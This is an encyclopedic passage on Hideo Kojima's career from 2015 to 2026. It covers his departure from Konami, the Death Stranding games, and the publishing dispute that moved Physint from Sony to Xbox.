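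One explanation for Kojima's departure is that he spent too much and took too long. TechRaptor, working from a translation of a Nikkei report, says he fell from favour because of the delay to Metal Gear Solid V. Rika Muranaka, a composer on the series, publicly supported part of this account in July 2015, saying that Konami had commissioned more than thirty songs from her that the games never used, and that Kojima lacked business sense. Kojima had admitted to a conflict between his own roles while making Ground Zeroes. As producer he was supposed to tone down risky material to protect sales, but as creator he wanted to keep it, and he did.

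Another explanation is that Konami had lost interest in expensive console games. The shift began with Dragon Collection, a cheap and very profitable mobile game from 2010, according to MCV's *New Konami report depicts harsh working conditions for staff*. Konami's profits rose by 147 per cent in the results it published in May 2015, so its managers had reason to think they were right. This explains why Konami would not want another game like The Phantom Pain, but not why it would take Kojima's name off the cover of one it had already paid for, when the name could only help sales.

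That decision is easier to understand as part of a fight over control. GameSpot's source described such a fight, and the March announcement openly moved power from the studios to headquarters. Konami renamed its other internal studios too, so the reorganisation wasn't aimed only at Kojima, but he had the most independence to lose. Bleeding Cool's *Hideo Kojima May Have Implied Why He And Konami Split* suggests that his later remark that managers of games for a global market need "a keen sense" for the work may hint at the reason, though he was speaking generally. The three explanations are compatible, since an overdue game that cost more than 10 billion yen would have given headquarters a strong argument for taking control from Kojima.

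The restructuring also ended the Los Angeles branch after two years. The branch had worked mainly on the online mode of Metal Gear Solid V. In interviews that Polygon published in October 2019, one former employee said that learning the Fox Engine had "completely changed my life", according to Metal Gear Informer's summary, *Former Kojima Productions Los Angeles staff members look back at their time*.

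### A new Kojima Productions

On 16 December 2015 Kojima announced an independent company, also called Kojima Productions. In Japanese, the new name differs from the old one by spelling "Kojima" in phonetic characters. He founded the company with Shinkawa, Metal Gear's artist, and Kenichiro Imaizumi, a producer of Metal Gear Solid V. The company had no office or equipment at first. Kojima borrowed a small room and wrote proposals on his computer and phone until the company moved into its own office in May 2016.

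Sony backed the studio's first game. The agreement covered only that game, which would appear on the PlayStation 4 before any PC version, and a Sony representative said the company was not investing in the studio itself, according to Morris (2015), in *Sony Nabs One of Gaming Industry's Biggest Developers*. The studio therefore had Sony's support and remained independent. Kojima had to create a new series because Konami held the rights to the games he was known for.

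He also needed a game engine, since Konami had kept the Fox Engine. Early in 2016 he toured game studios with Mark Cerny, the chief designer of the PlayStation 4. In Game Informer's *An Interview With Hideo Kojima* (2016), he said he already had an idea for the game and was looking for the tools to make it. He said he was also studying how Sony's teams worked, to find the best environment for his own team. CGMagazine's *Why Death Stranding is Therapy for Kojima* (2017) describes studios where people gathered in the kitchen and could start a conversation with anyone, and contrasts them with Konami as described in the Nikkei report.

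Kojima chose Decima, the game engine made by Guerrilla Games, a Sony-owned studio in Amsterdam, and opened a small office nearby. He took Media Molecule, a British studio, as a model for his company. He liked its relaxed atmosphere and the number of women who worked there. He planned to stop growing at about 100 employees, as Media Molecule had, which also suited his preference for small teams. He compared most Japanese studios to armies and said he wanted his to feel like a family.

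Kojima first hired people he knew. 80 Level's *A Closer Look at Kojima Productions Studio*, which summarises a visit by IGN, reports that he compared the first year to launching a spaceship, for which he needed a crew he trusted. But the staff were worried that Konami might sue. *An Audience With Hideo Kojima* (Parkin, 2016) reports that seven months after the founding, the studio would not say how many people it employed, and some staff refused to be photographed because they did not want anyone to know where they worked.

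### Metal Gear without Kojima

Konami said in August 2015 that Metal Gear was a key series and that it intended to make more. Since then it has released only one game with a new story, Metal Gear Survive (2018), in which players build defences against zombie-like creatures. Survive reused the Fox Engine and much of the material from The Phantom Pain, but reviewers liked it far less than that game. Konami then published a first Master Collection of older games in 2023 and released Metal Gear Solid Delta: Snake Eater, a remake of the 2004 game with its original story and voice recordings, in August 2025. A second Master Collection followed on 27 August 2026. Kojima worked on none of these releases, but all except Survive use designs and scripts he made as a Konami employee.

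### Two awards

In February 2016 the Academy of Interactive Arts & Sciences, an American industry body, inducted Kojima into its Hall of Fame. His new company was two months old and had not yet shown a game, so the honour was for his work at Konami. That December he accepted the Industry Icon Award in person at The Game Awards, which he had not attended the year before.

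## Death Stranding and the projects that followed, 2016 to 2026

Kojima showed Death Stranding, his new company's first game, in June 2016 at Sony's conference before the E3 trade fair. In the trailer Norman Reedus, whom he had cast in Silent Hills, wakes naked on a beach among dead sea creatures and weeps over a baby. The trailer gave little idea of what the player would do. A year later Shawn Layden, who ran Sony's games business in America, confirmed that an early version was playable but could not say what genre the game was.

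Full development started only in 2017, and Sony released Death Stranding for the PlayStation 4 on 8 November 2019. Kojima directed and designed it, and wrote it with Kenji Yano and Shuyo Murata, his co-writer on Metal Gear Solid 4. Shinkawa was again the artist. Reedus plays a courier, Sam Porter Bridges, alongside film actors including Mads Mikkelsen and Léa Seydoux. Guillermo del Toro and the Danish director Nicolas Winding Refn lent only their faces, and other actors supplied their characters' voices and movements.

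### One delivery

In the game's United States, the dead have crossed into the world of the living as creatures called BTs, which are normally invisible. When a BT consumes a living person, it causes an explosion on the scale of a nuclear bomb. The survivors live in isolated cities and shelters and depend on couriers. Sam has to travel from the east of the country to the west coast, delivering supplies and connecting each settlement to a communications network.

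A delivery begins at a terminal, where the player accepts an order, such as medicine for a shelter beyond a ridge. The player then decides what else to bring. A ladder, a climbing rope or a spare pair of boots may keep the delivery from failing, but each adds to the total weight, which affects how fast Sam moves and how soon he tires. Stacking packages high on his back also makes him top-heavy, so he sways when he turns.

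Walking in Death Stranding takes more attention than it does in most games. Sam stumbles on loose rocks and slides on steep slopes. If he starts to tip over, the player pulls one of the controller's triggers to bring him upright. Holding both triggers keeps him steady but slows him down. A bad fall scatters his packages and can damage their contents, and a river can carry them off. The rain, called timefall, ages whatever it touches, so a long wait in a storm also ruins the cargo.

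The player chooses the route. Sam's scanner marks the ground ahead as safe, risky or dangerous, and shows how deep rivers are. A ridge may be the shortest way, but Sam might not be able to climb it with a heavy load. A valley may be flat but full of MULEs, bandits who are obsessed with cargo and try to steal his. There may also be many BTs there. The game is closest to Metal Gear when the player creeps past them, with Sam holding his breath and a sensor on his shoulder pointing toward the nearest one.

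Suppose the player takes the ridge and lays a ladder against a cliff. The player gets no help from others on this first trip, because the area is not yet on the network. Once Sam reaches the shelter and connects it, other players' ladders, ropes and bridges start to appear, and the walk back over the ridge is usually much easier. The player's own ladder can also appear in other players' games. Players never meet, but they can thank a stranger for a useful bridge by giving it "likes", deliver a package that someone else dropped, or contribute materials to a shared road.

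Kojima based the concept of Death Stranding on a story by the Japanese novelist Kobo Abe, in which the stick and the rope are humanity's first tools, one for keeping bad things away and the other for holding good things close. He said most games give players sticks, and he wanted to give them ropes. He called Death Stranding the first "strand game" and compared it to Metal Gear, which came out before its genre had a name.

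As with Metal Gear, parts of the idea behind Death Stranding were older. Demon's Souls, a Japanese fantasy game from 2009, already let players leave written messages for strangers. Death Stranding went further by letting them leave objects, such as ladders and bridges, that change how hard the ground is to cross. Stealth became a genre because other studios adopted its rules, but few have adopted this feature.

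### A divided reception

Death Stranding averages 82 on Metacritic, well below the main Metal Gear Solid games. Scores varied widely, from 6.8 out of 10 at IGN to 9 out of 10 at GameSpot and a perfect 40 at Famitsu. Critics generally praised the acting, music and landscapes but disagreed about the deliveries and the story. Some found the walking absorbing, while others found it a chore that long cutscenes kept interrupting. The game still won more game-of-the-year awards than any other in 2019.

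Detractors called Death Stranding a "walking simulator", an often dismissive name for games in which the player does little except walk and look around. The label is fair about how much time Sam spends on foot but misleading about how the game works, because walking is effortless in those games, while in Death Stranding it is the main thing the player can fail at.

Kojima's own explanation was weaker. He told an Italian interviewer in November 2019 that the harshest criticism came from the United States, where people love first-person shooters, and that his game "flies higher". The GameSpot and IGN reviews don't fit that explanation, because GameSpot is American and IGN's reviewer was Australian.

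A few months after Death Stranding's release, the COVID-19 pandemic kept people at home and dependent on deliveries. Many commentators noticed the resemblance to the game, as others had with Metal Gear Solid 2 and social media. Kojima had written about isolated people who needed connecting, which now described nearly everyone, but he had not foreseen a pandemic.

Death Stranding had sold five million copies by March 2021. The studio later announced much larger numbers, 10 million in November 2022 and 20 million in 2025, but these are counts of players. They include people who played through a subscription, such as Microsoft's PC Game Pass, or who got the game when the Epic Games Store gave it away at Christmas 2022, so they are a poor guide to how much money it made.

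Some of those players were not on PlayStation. The publisher 505 Games released the Windows version in July 2020. An expanded edition, the Director's Cut, came out for the PlayStation 5 in September 2021 and later for Windows and Apple devices. Kojima disliked that name because a film director's cut restores what someone else removed, while this edition added new material. In November 2024, the Director's Cut came out for Xbox, and Kojima Productions announced that it had regained the rights to Death Stranding from Sony.

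### Death Stranding 2

Kojima discarded the story he had written for the sequel before the pandemic and started again. The first game presents connection as the cure for isolation, but Kojima had since watched people live through screens for months. The sequel's first trailer, released in December 2022, included the question "Should we have connected?" In the finished story, the artificial being who helps Sam extend the network turns out to want to use it to isolate people from one another permanently.

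Kojima changed the script again about halfway through development, according to the French singer Woodkid, who wrote much of the music. Woodkid recalls Kojima telling him it was a problem that test players liked the game too much. "If everyone likes it, it means it's mainstream," Kojima said. He wanted people to end up loving things they had disliked at first. Woodkid is the only source for this story, though he worked at the studio in person over three years. Any changes Kojima made did not make the game unpopular.

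Sony released Death Stranding 2: On the Beach for the PlayStation 5 on 26 June 2025, and a Windows version followed on 19 March 2026. Sam now crosses Mexico and Australia. The deliveries work as before, but he gets vehicles early, and players can eventually build a monorail that moves heavy loads between settlements. Earthquakes and sandstorms can spoil a planned route.

The fighting changes the most. In the first game, a dead body could cause one of the huge explosions, so killing a bandit was a serious problem. In the sequel, Sam's weapons are non-lethal by default, so the player can attack a camp without worrying about causing one. The player can also sneak in, using gadgets to distract guards, whose behaviour changes between day and night. These changes make the game much more like Metal Gear Solid V.

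Critics liked Death Stranding 2 better than the first game, and it averages about 89 on Metacritic. Many welcomed the smoother play, but others missed the struggle, since a player with a truck and a good gun has less reason to care about a ladder left by another player. The objection is reasonable, because difficult terrain made such help valuable.

### Physint: the announcement and the split

By then Kojima had promised to return to stealth games. He fell seriously ill in 2020. He and the studio's president, Shinji Hirano, told The Washington Post that Kojima and Jim Ryan, then the head of Sony Interactive Entertainment, agreed after the illness to make another stealth game. Kojima announced it in January 2024 under the working title Physint, with Columbia Pictures, Sony's film studio, as a partner. He described it as both a game and a film. Ryan left Sony soon afterwards.

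In mid-June 2026 Sony told Kojima and Hirano on a Zoom call that it was cancelling the project. According to VGC's *‘I was just shocked and surprised’* (2026), which summarises the interview, Hirano "went totally blank", while Kojima went back to his room and started working. Kojima could not tell his staff of nearly 200, about twice the limit he had planned in 2016, and he said that without funding "our studio could collapse". He also did not want to tell the actors he had already approached that their game was cancelled, as he had once had to do with Silent Hills.

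He found another publisher within three months. On 9 September Microsoft announced that Xbox Game Studios would publish Physint. In a statement quoted in Gematsu's *Physint to be published by Xbox Game Studios* (2026), Sony said that it had decided "to step away from collaborating" and that "our relationship remains strong", but gave no reason. Parreno (2026) points out in *Here's What Hideo Kojima And PlayStation Said About Sony Dropping PHYSINT* that nine minutes after Sony's statement, Kojima posted that Sony had "unexpectedly" notified him that it would cancel the game. Parreno concludes that the split was clearly not amicable.

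The two statements describe the same decision, but Sony's could suggest that it had left a project that was going ahead without it. In June, the project had no other publisher. Both companies had reason to stay polite, since Sony still publishes Death Stranding 2.

### Why Sony withdrew

On 11 September, Bloomberg's Jason Schreier reported an explanation, citing people familiar with the project. According to Gematsu's summary of the report, *Bloomberg* (2026), Physint had missed deadlines and was on course to go "well over budget", with years of work left. Both Death Stranding games had fallen short of Sony's revenue expectations, and Sony was reluctant to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on another game that would later appear on other companies' machines.

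The report also described changes at Sony. According to GamesRadar+'s *After Death Stranding missed expectations, Sony reportedly axed Physint*, the company had become stricter about project deadlines after several expensive online games failed, and it was moving away from PC releases. Many executives close to Kojima had left. Andrew House, who announced Sony's first deal with the studio in 2015, had gone by the end of 2017.

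Kojima Productions responded on 20 September, calling the report "unsubstantiated speculation", objecting that none of the claims came from a named source, and saying the studio was "in a healthy, profitable state". GamingBolt's *Kojima Productions Encourages “Skepticism” About Reported Reasons for PlayStation Dropping Physint* noted that the studio had not outright denied the report. The studio did not say in its statement that Physint had met its deadlines or that Death Stranding 2 had met Sony's target. A studio can also be profitable while its publisher is disappointed, because the publisher pays for development and takes most of the risk.

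The commercial part of Bloomberg's account is the easiest to believe, because much of it matches what was already public. Both games reached other platforms, and the studio had taken back the rights to the first. GamesRadar+ also carried a report that the Death Stranding games had broken even, "but not by much". The claim about missed deadlines depends on unnamed people, but an American actors' strike would explain some lost time without any mismanagement. Kojima said at the end of 2024 that the strike had stopped casting for Physint, and performance capture was not due to begin until 2026. He says he doesn't know why Sony cancelled the game (Parreno, 2026, *Hideo Kojima Doesn't Know Why PlayStation Cancelled PHYSINT*).

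### Who owns Physint

According to Gematsu, Kojima Productions owns Physint, and only the publishing rights have moved to Xbox. The copyright line under the studio's announcement, *XBOX CONFIRMED AS NEW PARTNER FOR PHYSINT* (2026), names the company and Kojima personally, not Sony or Microsoft. Because the studio owns the game, Sony's withdrawal did not end it. When Konami cancelled Silent Hills, Kojima could not take it to another publisher because Konami owned the series.

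Ownership probably also made Physint less attractive to Sony, which would have been paying for a new series that its owner could take to a competitor. Xbox accepted those terms. A spokesperson called betting on Kojima "an easy call", and people familiar with Xbox's strategy told Bloomberg that it plans to release the game on its console and on PC.

The change left Kojima undecided about whether to keep using Sony's Decima engine and unsure whether Physint would come to PlayStation, according to GamesRadar+'s *Hideo Kojima doesn't know if Physint will release on PlayStation*. At the Tokyo Game Show in September 2026, he announced the Swedish actor Bill Skarsgård as the lead, joining Charlee Fraser, Ma Dong-seok and Minami Hamabe. The new poster reads "The Next Cold War Begins". The game had no release date.

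### OD and the films

Xbox was already publishing OD, a horror anthology that Kojima is making with Jordan Peele, the director of Get Out. Kojima announced the partnership with Microsoft in June 2022, saying the game needed Microsoft's cloud technology, and revealed the title in December 2023. It is his first horror game since P.T. A September 2025 trailer, "Knock", shows someone lighting candles in a dark house while something knocks. Its first-person view and slow pace resemble those of P.T. Kojima has said the game is about testing the limits of a person's fear, but he has not explained how it plays or what the cloud technology is for.

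Kojima said other publishers thought the idea was "crazy", according to GamesRadar+'s *Hideo Kojima says Xbox had "never seen" anything like Physint*. The actors' strike also delayed OD by stopping the filming and scanning of its cast. OD had no release date in September 2026 either, though GamingBolt judged it further along than Physint.

Kojima Productions is also turning Death Stranding into films and television:

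- A24, the American company known for independent films, is making a live-action film with Hammerstone Studios and Square Peg. Michael Sarnoski, who made Pig, is its writer and director.
- Death Stranding: Mosquito is an animated film from ABC Animation and Lyrical Animation.
- Death Stranding Isolations is a Japanese animated series from E&H Production, due on Disney+ in 2027.

Neither film has a release date. Kojima, who wanted to become a film director, is helping to produce these adaptations but has left the directing to others. His agreement with Xbox covers film and television as well as games.

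In 2026 Kojima said he had no interest in AI art, although he had appeared in a short film that a partner made with AI. He also said he was worried about AI's future role in creative fields.

### Later honours

BAFTA gave Kojima its Fellowship, its highest honour, in 2020. In 2022 Japan's education minister awarded him an arts prize in the media arts category. Famitsu has given perfect scores to four games he directed: Metal Gear Solid 4, Peace Walker, The Phantom Pain and Death Stranding.
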